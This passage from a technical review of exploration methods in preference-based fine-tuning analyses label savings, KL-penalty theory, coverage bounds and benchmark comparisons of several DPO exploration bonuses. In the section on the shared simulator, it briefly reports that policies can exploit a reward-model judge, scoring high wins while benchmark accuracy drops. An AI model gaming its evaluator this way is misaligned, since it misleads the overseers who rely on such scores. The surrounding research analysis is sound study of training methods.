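They don't explain why the nudge works, but the formula points to a possible reason. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7, the two responses receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. These sum to zero, so only the difference between the two log-probabilities matters, as in DPO. Both can then fall while probability moves to text that the policy never sampled and the reward model never scored. With ε = 0.02, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18, so on balance the update favours text the policy has produced.

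This may also reduce variety. The policy draws only from its five most likely tokens, so the extra pushes tend to raise the probability of those five at the expense of all the others. If the responses were exact random samples from the policy, the pushes would cancel out on average. XPO's bonus has the opposite sign.

### How much comes from the choice of pair

The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training, but Asghari and colleagues also ran two methods in between:

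| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy, updated every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated every 64 labels | The pair of the 16 with the largest variance |

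Only the last two rows isolate the choice of pair. The information-directed method has the highest plotted win rates. Periodic and online training both help but don't match it, according to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper. The paper gives no label count for online training alone, so its tenfold saving can't be divided precisely between online updating and pair choice. If each cut the number of labels by a factor of about three, the combined saving would be roughly tenfold.

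Other differences contribute to the tenfold figure. The offline policy trained on random pairs without the nudge, while both online methods used the nudge and added the best and worst of 16 responses. The periodic method adds nothing to the comparison at 20,000 labels, because it is identical to offline training until its first policy update at 25,600.

To see how many labels choosing from a pool could save, suppose a policy gives two kinds of response, A and B, and only a comparison of A with B is informative. If a fraction q of responses are B, two random responses are of different kinds with probability 2q(1 − q). A rule that always finds an A–B pair when a pool of m responses contains one succeeds with probability 1 − q^m − (1 − q)^m.

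| B's share of responses | Random pair is informative | Best pair of 16 is informative | Labels saved, pool of 16 | Labels saved, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 4.5-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 1% | 2.0% | 15% | 7.5-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 7.9-fold | 48-fold |

In this example, the saving can't exceed half the size of the pool. A real learner could save more labels, because the variance rule also stops choosing comparisons whose outcome the learner has already learned. It could save fewer if the heads' predictions differ in ways that don't matter.

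No selection rule can help when the pool contains no B. Top-5 sampling makes this more likely, because a response that needs a token outside the top five at any point can't appear until training changes the policy. Choosing pairs reduces the labels wasted on responses the policy already produces, but it doesn't direct the policy toward ones it rarely or never produces.

The reward model also matters. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model. This beat offline training but was not competitive with their online method. With a reward model, each label can make the scores more accurate for many responses that no rater has seen, and step 5 uses those scores on prompts without labels. Most of the DPO-based methods don't use labels in this second way.

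### Extrapolating to a thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion labels used offline. This figure comes from fitting the win rates of both methods with the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two fitted curves equal gives the number of offline labels that n chosen labels are worth:

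$$n_{\mathrm{off}}=a_{\mathrm{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b/b_{\mathrm{off}}}.$$

The saving, n_off/n, therefore grows like n raised to the power b/b_off − 1. It rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times b_off. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. With the same starting point, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold.

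The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess based on extending two curves. The experiments used at most 200,000 training prompts, with one label each. Projecting the exploring method to a million labels extends its curve fivefold, but the offline curve must be extended to 5,000 times as many labels as were collected. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a 99% win rate requires a reward gap of about 4.6 on a typical prompt, and the gap would have to grow without limit for the win rate to approach 100%. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than the exploring method, no number of offline labels would match it, and the saving would be infinite. If the exploring method levelled off at the lower win rate, the saving could be far less than a thousandfold.

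### One simulator for labels and evaluation

The same Gemini-based simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. The 1,000 evaluation prompts were new, but a policy that had learned the simulator's biases would still score well on them.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), when a small reward model supplied the labels, some policies beat the starting model in more than 90% of comparisons judged by that reward model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The Gemini-based simulator used by Asghari and colleagues should be much harder to exploit, but they support their result only with the simulator's win rates and a few sample responses.

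Human raters may also find the selected pairs hard to compare. The simulator samples its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, so its errors depend only on the reward gap, as the learner assumes. A person comparing two long arguments that reach different conclusions may lose patience or misread one of them. If the pairs on which the heads disagree also take people more effort, the labels will be noisier than those in the experiment, and each will cost more.

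### Combining uncertainty with reward

Like infomax, the variance rule ignores whether either response is good. This was a weakness of infomax with a fixed language model, but it matters less when the policy improves, because most of its responses are then worth knowing about. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this explanation in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. Their method, SEA, uses Thompson sampling to choose the first response. If paid raters supply the labels, SEA chooses the second response to maximize the heads' disagreement about how it compares with the first. If the labels come from live users, SEA chooses the second response with another Thompson draw, so that both are likely to be good.

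In a test of three rules with a policy that kept learning, SEA's mixed rule produced the best final policy, followed by pure variance and then double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling showed users the best responses during training, and pure variance showed the worst. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two responses of similarly high quality, which users like but which produce small updates.

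On a summarisation task with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA reached the same win rates as passive online training with two to five times fewer labels. Both methods updated the policy online, so this comparison shows the effect of exploration more clearly than the DeepMind result does. But the methods differ in more than how they choose pairs, because SEA also trains the policy on extra pairs labelled by its own heads. In tests on the smallest model, choosing pairs with the ensemble helped by itself, and the extra pairs helped further. A version with a fixed policy stopped improving once its reward model converged.

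Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, put reward and information into one objective. In each round, their learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,I(\pi),$$

where the first term is the policy's expected value under the learner's current beliefs, and I(π) is the information that data from the policy would give about the environment. They prove that regret, averaged over the environments the learner considers possible, grows like √T. Because the full environment of a large problem is too complicated to learn, the theory substitutes a simplified version of it.

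Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed, but their pair selection has no value term. The variance does measure information reasonably well. If the heads are equally credible, the information in a label, in nats, is at least twice the variance. In the three-head example, the label on pair 2 carries 0.081 nats and the label on pair 1 carries 0.003.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) computes uncertainty from the policy itself, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. Its elliptical bonus uses the gradient of DPO's implied reward, compressed to 8,192 numbers, as features. In each round, the policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selects 50 of the 3,000 pairs for labeling. It updates its record of selected pairs after each choice, so later choices in the same batch favor pairs that differ from those already selected. Asghari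 and colleagues instead choose each prompt's pair independently, so all 64 labels in a batch could reduce the same uncertainty.

With the same number of labels, models of 2 to 7 billion parameters earned higher rewards when trained with ActiveDPO than with random selection or two other methods. But on one task with the 7-billion-parameter model, ActiveDPO's lead had nearly disappeared by the last round, and Lin and colleagues say that selection generally matters less for larger models. A reward model provided both the labels and the final scores in these tests.

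### What other groups found

No independent group appears to have repeated the DeepMind experiment. Doing so would be difficult because the prompts come from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to provide enough detail to reproduce the results. For example, they leave out the size of the nudge.

The closest test of the variance rule is *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which also uses an ensemble of heads but takes its candidates from 30 open models instead of the policy in training, so the rater sees responses the policy would never write. The best rules chose pairs that were likely to differ widely in quality. One draws two reward functions from the ensemble and pairs the best response under the first with the worst under the second. Another picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of one response's chance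 of winning. These rules outperformed infomax and double Thompson sampling overall, and the data they selected matched or beat data sets built without active selection, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

That result seems to conflict with the DeepMind one because the two methods use a labelled pair differently. In DPO, the policy learns from the same pair the rater judges, so a clear difference in quality is useful even when the label is predictable. Asghari and colleagues can send the rater an uncertain pair, which is more informative for the reward model, and still train the policy on the best and worst responses.

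Oh and colleagues found almost no saving. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and compared choosing pairs at random with active preference learning. With a strong reward model as the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had win rates of about 50–60% under both methods, with no significant difference. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it did prevent some failures. On a harmlessness task with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a few runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged with those judges.

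This is weak evidence against the variance rule, because the method Oh and colleagues tested doesn't measure disagreement between plausible reward functions. It picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which are the pairs whose outcome the policy predicts most confidently. Lin and colleagues explain that such pairs help early on, when many confident predictions are wrong, and become uninformative as the predictions improve. In their tests, the same method did worse than random selection on Llama 2.

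Oh and colleagues suggest that they got their result because a modern model's own responses are already informative enough for it to learn nearly as much from random pairs as from selected ones. This explanation would also apply to better measures of uncertainty. If it is right, choosing pairs should save the most labels where labels on random pairs are most often wasted, as in the rows of the calculation above where B is rare.

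## When is ordinary sampling enough?

Since late 2025, theorists have found several conditions under which deliberate exploration is provably unnecessary, which is consistent with Oh and colleagues' claim that a modern model's own responses are informative enough. A model trained with ordinary sampling learns quickly when β is large relative to the rewards, or when the reference policy already produces every ingredient of a good response fairly often. These results don't contradict the lower bound that Xie and colleagues proved for passive exploration, because the wait for a rare response can still be very long but appears as a constant in the new theorems.

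### How a KL penalty keeps every response in play

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a learner with no exploration bonus and no measure of uncertainty. In each round, a rater compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The learner then fits a reward function to all the labels so far, and its next policy is the exact optimum for that reward. "Greedy" means that the learner treats its reward estimate as correct, although the policy still samples responses at random.

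A gambler who always plays the machine with the better average can get stuck, as machine A and machine B showed earlier. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the normalising constant Z(x). Every policy that is optimal for some reward function therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}.$$

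Suppose the gambler's reference policy plays both machines equally often, and the gambler believes that A pays 60% of the time and, wrongly, that B never pays. At β = 1, the optimal policy under that belief still plays B 35% of the time, so the gambler soon discovers the mistake. At β = 0.1, it plays B about once in 400 rounds, and at β = 0.05 about once in 163,000.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof that turns this limit into a regret bound:

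1. The shortfall in one round is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward. The average runs over the responses of a policy that is optimal for some blend of the fitted and true rewards.
2. That policy and all the policies that supplied past responses are optimal for some reward. No response can therefore be more than e^(2/β) times as likely under one of them as under another. The squared error in step 1 is at most e^(2/β) times the squared error on the labelled data.
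3. After t labels, the average squared error on the labelled data is of order 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors.
4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

Bradley-Terry labels leave an unknown constant in the fitted reward for each prompt, so the proof measures rewards relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The algorithm therefore takes its second response from the reference policy.

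The original proof multiplies log T by the eluder dimension, d, which measures how long new data can stay hard to predict from earlier data. Wang and colleagues replace d with another factor of log T. For preferences that no reward function can describe, their refined analysis also reduces the e^(9/β) in the original constant to e^(1/β).

### What the constant hides

The bound in the main theorem of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The full constant, given in the appendix, is (4/β)e^(2/β + 1), or about 50 billion at β = 0.1. The shortfall in a single round can't exceed 2, so at this β the bound is uninformative until the rater has labelled more than 25 billion pairs.

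The worst case really does get exponentially harder as β shrinks. Take responses A and B again, with rewards of 0 and 1, and let the reference policy produce B with probability e^(−1/(2β)). The table shows how long a learner that samples from the reference policy waits for a pair with two different responses, and what it loses in each round until then:

| β | Reference probability of B | Average pairs until the first useful one | Loss per round from missing B | Constant in the greedy bound |
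|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 2 | 0.11 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 75 | 0.49 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0045% | 11,000 | 0.50 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10^−20 % | 3 × 10^21 | 0.50 | 8 × 10^89 |

At β = 0.05, the learner accumulates about 5,500 in regret before it first compares A with B, and little more once it has learned which is better. Its regret therefore levels off, and the log T theorem holds. But a trainer with a budget of 5,000 labels would probably see no progress. The greedy theorem fixes β and lets T grow, while the lower bound fixes the budget and shrinks β.

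Xie and colleagues' lower bound is for a learner that draws both responses from the current policy, while the greedy algorithm draws one from the reference policy. This difference doesn't explain the apparent conflict. Until a learner finds B, its current policy is still the reference policy, so the two samplers are identical and both fail on the same construction.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether the exponential factor is fundamental. The lower bound implies that some of it is, but the exponent in the worst case for ordinary sampling could be anywhere between 1/(8β), from the lower bound, and 2/β, from the guarantee.

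Optimism can avoid the exponential factor, at least in a simpler problem. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses among K responses and sees a noisy score for each choice instead of a comparison. With an optimistic bonus, its regret over T rounds is of order (K/β) log² T. They also prove that no learner can do better than order (K/β) log T in the worst case. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore only doubles the bound. Once β falls below about √(K/T), the penalty no longer helps, and regret grows like √(KT) as in an ordinary bandit. With ten responses and 10,000 rounds, this threshold is about 0.03. These bounds don't transfer directly to a language model, where K would be the number of possible texts.

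### When optimism costs more than it saves

Wang and colleagues compare the two kinds of guarantee. The greedy bound is smaller when e^(2/β) log T is less than the eluder dimension. Over 10,000 rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above about 68 at β = 1 and above 4.5 billion at β = 0.1. A large neural network's eluder dimension might well exceed even the higher number, but then neither bound would be informative. Because the comparison is between two upper bounds, it can't prove which learner does better.

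Their simulation used three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and directly observed rewards. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism when β was moderate or large. As β fell toward its lowest value of 0.0005, greedy sampling sometimes stayed on a poor response, and optimism did better.

The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* cover only the easy end of this range. They use six responses, five-dimensional features and five runs per setting. At β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than two optimistic learners with small bonuses, and the curves had similar shapes. Further runs tested greedy sampling alone, with β as low as 1/3. If rewards span a range of 1, no response can fall below 5% of its reference probability even at β = 1/3, so none of these runs could have shown the failure that Xie and colleagues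 describe.

A strong penalty also leaves less to learn. Ji and colleagues point out that low KL-regularised regret doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret. In the example where the reference policy produces the better response 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 produces it only 23% of the time. A learner with zero regularised regret would therefore still give the worse response to more than three-quarters of prompts. Its total gain over the reference policy would be about 0.06.

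### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues study the version of iterative DPO that practitioners run, with both responses drawn from the current policy. They argue that the model learns a little from a first batch sampled from a poor policy, which moves the policy closer to the target. The updated policy's responses then cover the target better, so the model learns more from the next batch.

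Some analyses measure coverage by the features of responses instead of by the probability of whole texts. A policy covers the target well if its responses vary, in every combination of features, at least roughly as much as the target's do. Suppose a response involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to give an example. The reference policy chooses yes 30% of the time for each, and the target does so 70% of the time. A response with all 20 features is 23 million times as likely under the target. But each feature has the same variance under both policies, so the reference policy covers the target perfectly by this measure. The learner can learn about each choice from the rater's preferences between ordinary pairs, without having to sample a response with all 20 features.

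A single rare feature is enough to make coverage poor, however common the other features are. For example, if the reference policy uses some strategy once in a million responses, that feature hardly varies in its samples.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. C(r) is at most e^(2r) and can be much smaller. The starting distance is at most R, which is roughly the scale of the rewards divided by β. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, a batch of n labels changes the distance as follows:

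$$r_{\mathrm{new}}^2\;\approx\;\frac{R^2}{n}\,C(r_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

The distance is sure to shrink only if n exceeds about C(R). Above that threshold, it shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of about R/√n. Offline training draws every label from the reference policy, so C(R) never improves. The table applies the formula with R = 5, C(r) = e^(2r) and batches of 100,000 labels:

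| Labels so far | Distance, online | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 200,000 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 300,000 | 0.019 | 1.4 |

Offline training would need about 1.6 billion labels to get as close to the target as online training does with 300,000. Kim and colleagues prove that some problems are this hard for any offline learner. To come within ε of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of C(R)/ε² labels, while an online learner needs only the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε).

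When coverage is poor, online sampling still needs a large batch to get started. In this example, the first update is not guaranteed to help if the batch is smaller than about 22,000, and this threshold can grow exponentially as β shrinks. Kim and colleagues accept that this requirement is unavoidable when the first responses come from the reference policy. Ordinary online sampling needs roughly one batch of this size per round, for a few rounds, whereas offline training needs that much data again for every gain in accuracy.

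The theory also suggests that, if coverage improves quickly enough, the trainer can divide the labelling budget into a large first batch, smaller middle batches, and another large batch at the end for precision. Most experiments in this field use batches of equal size.

When β is small, the theorem can require an enormous batch for a problem that is easy in practice. It assumes that every combination of features varies under the target policy itself, and the batch threshold is inversely proportional to the smallest variance. With a small β, the best policy hardly ever produces a worse response, so that variance can be tiny. In the example where the reference policy produces the better response 10% of the time, it is about 2 × 10^−8 at β = 0.05. The required batch is so large because the theorem requires the learner to get the probability of a very rare bad response right.

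Kim and colleagues' experiments support online training but don't test the predicted rate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.05. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three online rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of pairs. In a summarisation test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off or got worse after its first pass. However, the offline run reused the labels from the first online round, so the online run saw five times as many labelled pairs. Neither experiment includes an exploring method.

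### When only the top-ranked response matters

Someone who uses a trained reward model to choose a single response doesn't need the exact probabilities of all the others. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore scores the learner differently. The score after each round is the gap in true reward between the best response and the one that the fitted reward ranks highest. The rater still compares random samples from the current policy.

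If the best response to every prompt leads all others by a fixed margin, the total loss stays below a constant, no matter how many rounds follow. Any reward function that picks a wrong response then loses at least some minimum amount of reward. It also predicts the labels measurably worse than the true reward function does, because the KL penalty prevents any response from disappearing from the samples. The chance that such a function still fits the labels best therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels. If that chance were 0.99^t after t labels, for example, the learner would make about 100 mistakes in total. By the same reasoning, the loss from learning on a fixed data set sampled from the reference policy falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

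This bound also depends on β. For pairs of responses whose centred rewards are at most B in absolute value, Kang's constant contains a factor of e^(8B/β), which is about 5 × 10^34 when B = 1 and β = 0.1. The constant also grows when the best response is rare under the reference policy, because an error about a rare response hardly affects the fit to the labels.

The margin assumption is much stronger than it sounds because it rules out near-ties, which a language model can almost always produce by changing a comma. Kang argues that people can't reliably distinguish such responses anyway, but the theorem excludes these cases instead of treating the responses as equally good.

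The margin must also hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not only the true one. A reward model with continuously adjustable weights violates this assumption, because if its weights change gradually until it scores response B above response A instead of the reverse, the two must tie at some point. The exception is a model whose settings all agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is most natural for a finite list of clearly different reward functions.

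Kang's simulation has this problem, as the paper acknowledges, because one of the fitted rewards ties every response. The simulation uses six responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and values of β from 1/3 to 1. Kang searched through 47 randomly generated problems for one with a margin of at least 0.2. In that problem, the learner was picking the best response almost every time well before round 100. This is good evidence that a learner can identify the best response before it has settled all the probabilities, although the best response was never hard to find in this simulation.

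### What β means in a real training run

The three guarantees and the lower bound use different samplers, but β affects all of them:

| Result | Pair the rater compares | What it proves | Effect of a small β |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Current policy against reference | Regret of order log T | Constant of order e^(2/β)/β |
| Kim and colleagues | Two from the current policy | Distance shrinks by a constant factor per round | Minimum batch up to e^(2R), with R proportional to 1/β |
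| Kang | Two or more from the current policy | Bounded total loss from the top-ranked response | Constant with a factor of e^(8B/β) |
| Xie and colleagues, lower bound | Two from the current policy | Possible failure for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds | Failure lasts exponentially longer |

According to Kim and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. The largest possible probability ratio depends on the range of the rewards divided by β, and real rewards can span much more than 1. If they span 6.9, as in the earlier example of correct and wrong answers, the largest possible ratio at β = 0.1 is e^69, or about 10^30.

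The penalty weakens further when the latest model replaces the reference policy after each round, as in the SELM and SE-POPO experiments. Kim and colleagues show that if every round reaches its exact optimum for the same reward r, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref·e^(Kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference. Three rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.033.

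At these settings, the worst-case guarantees for ordinary sampling are too weak to be useful in practice. Ordinary sampling can still work with a small β, because it fails only if good responses are also rare. In Feng and colleagues' online DPO run at β = 0.1, the reported reward and objective imply a KL divergence of about 21.5 from the reference policy. A typical response from the trained model was therefore about two billion times as likely under that model as under the reference. Spread over 200 tokens, this is an increase of only about 11% in the probability of each token. Ordinary sampling can teach all the changes if training mostly makes many common choices a little more common, but it may miss much of the gain if that depends on one strategy the model almost never tries. We can't tell which case applies from the probability ratio for whole responses.

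### What the base model must already be able to write

Deliberate exploration can avoid the long wait for labels, but a model still has to generate the rare response. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the labels a learner requests separately from the responses it samples from a model, which they use as a measure of computation. Their theory covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation.

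As XPO's guarantee showed, a learner can get by with few labels even when the base model's coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must sample a number of responses of at least the order of

$$\min\Big\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\Big\}.$$

This holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class, not just the base model. Exploration can therefore replace labels with computation, but the learner still has to search for good responses.

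In the earlier example, XPO tried response B after a single round, even though the reference policy produced it only once in a thousand samples. That doesn't contradict the lower bound, because one of the learner's two candidate policies already produced B nearly every time. In a real training run, the learner has to construct such a policy without knowing what B looks like.

Whether ordinary sampling is enough depends on how rare the desired response is. If it appears once in a million samples of 200 tokens each, finding it takes about 200 million tokens, which is affordable if the search saves hundreds of thousands of human labels. If it appears once in a trillion samples, the search takes about 200 trillion tokens.

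Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that nearly reaches both limits. It uses extra computation when generating responses to narrow the search with the base model's samples before it explores. The number of labels grows only polynomially with the number of features, 1/β and 1/ε, and the amount of sampling grows polynomially with the coverage ratio and the number of labels.

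Changing only the training loss can't make a method efficient in both labels and computation. Foster and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a method that explores only with policies from its own class, as XPO does, even when the base model has good coverage. This is a theoretical reason to prefer methods that generate many candidates and choose among them over methods that only add a bonus to DPO.

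Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time takes much less computation, because the amount needed depends on how well the base model covers individual tokens rather than whole responses. If the best policy makes each of 200 tokens at most 1.5 times as likely as the base model does, it can still make the whole response about 10^35 times as likely. The base model would then cover each token well but almost never write the complete response.

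## What do the benchmark trials of exploration bonuses show?

The worst-case guarantees are too weak to predict how a real training run will go at the small values of β that practitioners use. XPO, SELM, VPO, COPO, SE-POPO and the general exploratory bonus have all been tested by their developers on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They typically score about two points higher than iterative DPO on chat benchmarks, but two runs of the same method can differ by more than that.

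### Scores after three rounds

The table gives percentage scores after the last round of training. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates, judged by a GPT-4 model. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder questions. On the held-out prompts, the judge is the reward model that labelled the training pairs.

| Bonus | Starting model | Rounds | Labels from | Test | DPO | With bonus | Gain |
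|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B preference model | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.0 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B preference model | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | +2.3 |
| XPO, run by Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.10 | 38.23 | +2.1 |
| XPO, run by Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B reward model | Held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.01 | +0.6 |
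| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.10 | 40.12 | +4.0 |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B reward model | Held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.33 | +1.0 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 1 of DPO, then 3 | 0.4B ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.1 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 0.4B ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.5 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 1 of DPO, then 3 | 0.4B ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 0.0 |
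| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 1 of DPO, then 3 | 0.4B ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.19 | 26.91 | +4.7 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 0.4B ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.17 | 35.54 | +2.4 |
| Li, Oh and Li's three bonuses | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 8B reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 | −0.8 to +2.6 |

These rows contain fewer independent comparisons than they seem to. VPO's DPO scores come from the SELM paper, and the DPO and SELM scores that Bai and colleagues report match that paper's exactly. A single DPO result on Zephyr, 22.19, is therefore the baseline for three methods. If that run scored low by chance, all three look better than they are. DEPO's AlpacaEval 2 baselines also match the SE-POPO paper's to one decimal place, so they may not come from new runs.

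VPO's headline score of 22.53 comes from the first round, and VPO scored slightly below DPO after both later rounds. Its developers also tried two ways of ranking responses and reported the better result. VPO's second-round scores, 21.84 with the length adjustment and 18.78 without it, are identical to SELM's, which may be a copying error.

In a separate test on summarisation, VPO won 44.7% of comparisons with online DPO, lost 41.0% and tied the rest. With a bonus ten times stronger, it won 45.0% and lost 40.7%. Leaving out ties, VPO won about 52% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin flip would take roughly 2,000 comparisons.

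### How much chance could explain

Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can produce win rates 3 to 4 points apart. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, differences that large would be uncommon but not rare. With one run of each method, a bonus that does nothing would then appear to gain at least 2 points about one time in six. To distinguish a true 2-point gain from noise, a trial would need about five runs of each method, and even then the gain would be only about two standard errors.

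AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, although comparing two models on the same prompts cancels part of that error.

The timing of the gains is a further clue. In the first round, every method trains on responses from the same starting model, so any benefit from exploring should appear only later. The table shows each method's lead over DPO after each round:

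| Method and test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| XPO, Arena-Hard | −0.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| SE-POPO, held-out prompts | +0.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| SELM on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM on Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| VPO on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| COPO on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
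| COPO on Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |

XPO, SE-POPO and SELM follow the expected pattern of little or no lead at first and a gain later, while VPO and COPO do not. COPO has the largest lead in the table, but that lead was already present after the first round.

Results on academic benchmarks are mixed. XPO scored higher than DPO on all five benchmarks in Xie and colleagues' main table, including GSM8K (76.0% against 72.9%), but lower on all four in their appendix. Chen and colleagues found that, of nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

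### A rerun of three bonuses

Developers have an interest in their own method doing well, so a comparison by someone else is more informative. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* includes one, although its authors were also testing bonuses of their own. They trained every method for three rounds with the same prompts and the same reward model as the rater. They then drew 64 responses to each held-out prompt and used that reward model to compute win rates against the starting model:

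| Method | Win rate, Llama-3-8B | Average reward, Llama-3-8B | Win rate, Mistral-7B | Average reward, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.11% | 0.8050 | 78.42% | 0.7480 |
| SELM | 74.19% | 0.8126 | 77.56% | 0.7530 |
| XPO | 72.40% | 0.8119 | 79.71% | 0.7492 |
| VPO | 71.61% | 0.7971 | 78.57% | 0.7426 |
| −π bonus | 74.34% | 0.8156 | 81.00% | 0.7542 |
| 1/π bonus | 74.76% | 0.8102 | 80.00% | 0.7554 |
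| arctanh bonus | 74.98% | 0.8080 | 79.71% | 0.7559 |

The ranking of the three older bonuses depends on the model. SELM was the best of them on Llama but the worst on Mistral, where it scored below DPO. XPO was the best on Mistral but scored below DPO on Llama. Across both models, the three bonuses averaged 0.1 points below DPO. Chen and colleagues had started from the same Llama model and used the same set of prompts, but with a different reward model. In their trial, XPO beat DPO by 0.6 points on held-out prompts, whereas here it lost by 0.7.

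The new bonuses all beat DPO on both models, but it is unclear why they should beat XPO. When a response's probability is small, the arctanh bonus is almost exactly XPO's bonus at half strength. Yet it scored 2.6 points higher than XPO on Llama and the same on Mistral. The difference could be due to the strength of the bonus, applying it only to rejected responses, or chance.

The arctanh bonus also had the highest win rate on Llama's held-out prompts, but on AlpacaEval 2 it scored 24.90, below DPO's 25.72. The −π bonus had the best AlpacaEval 2 score, 28.27. Li, Oh and Li don't report AlpacaEval 2 scores for SELM, XPO or VPO.

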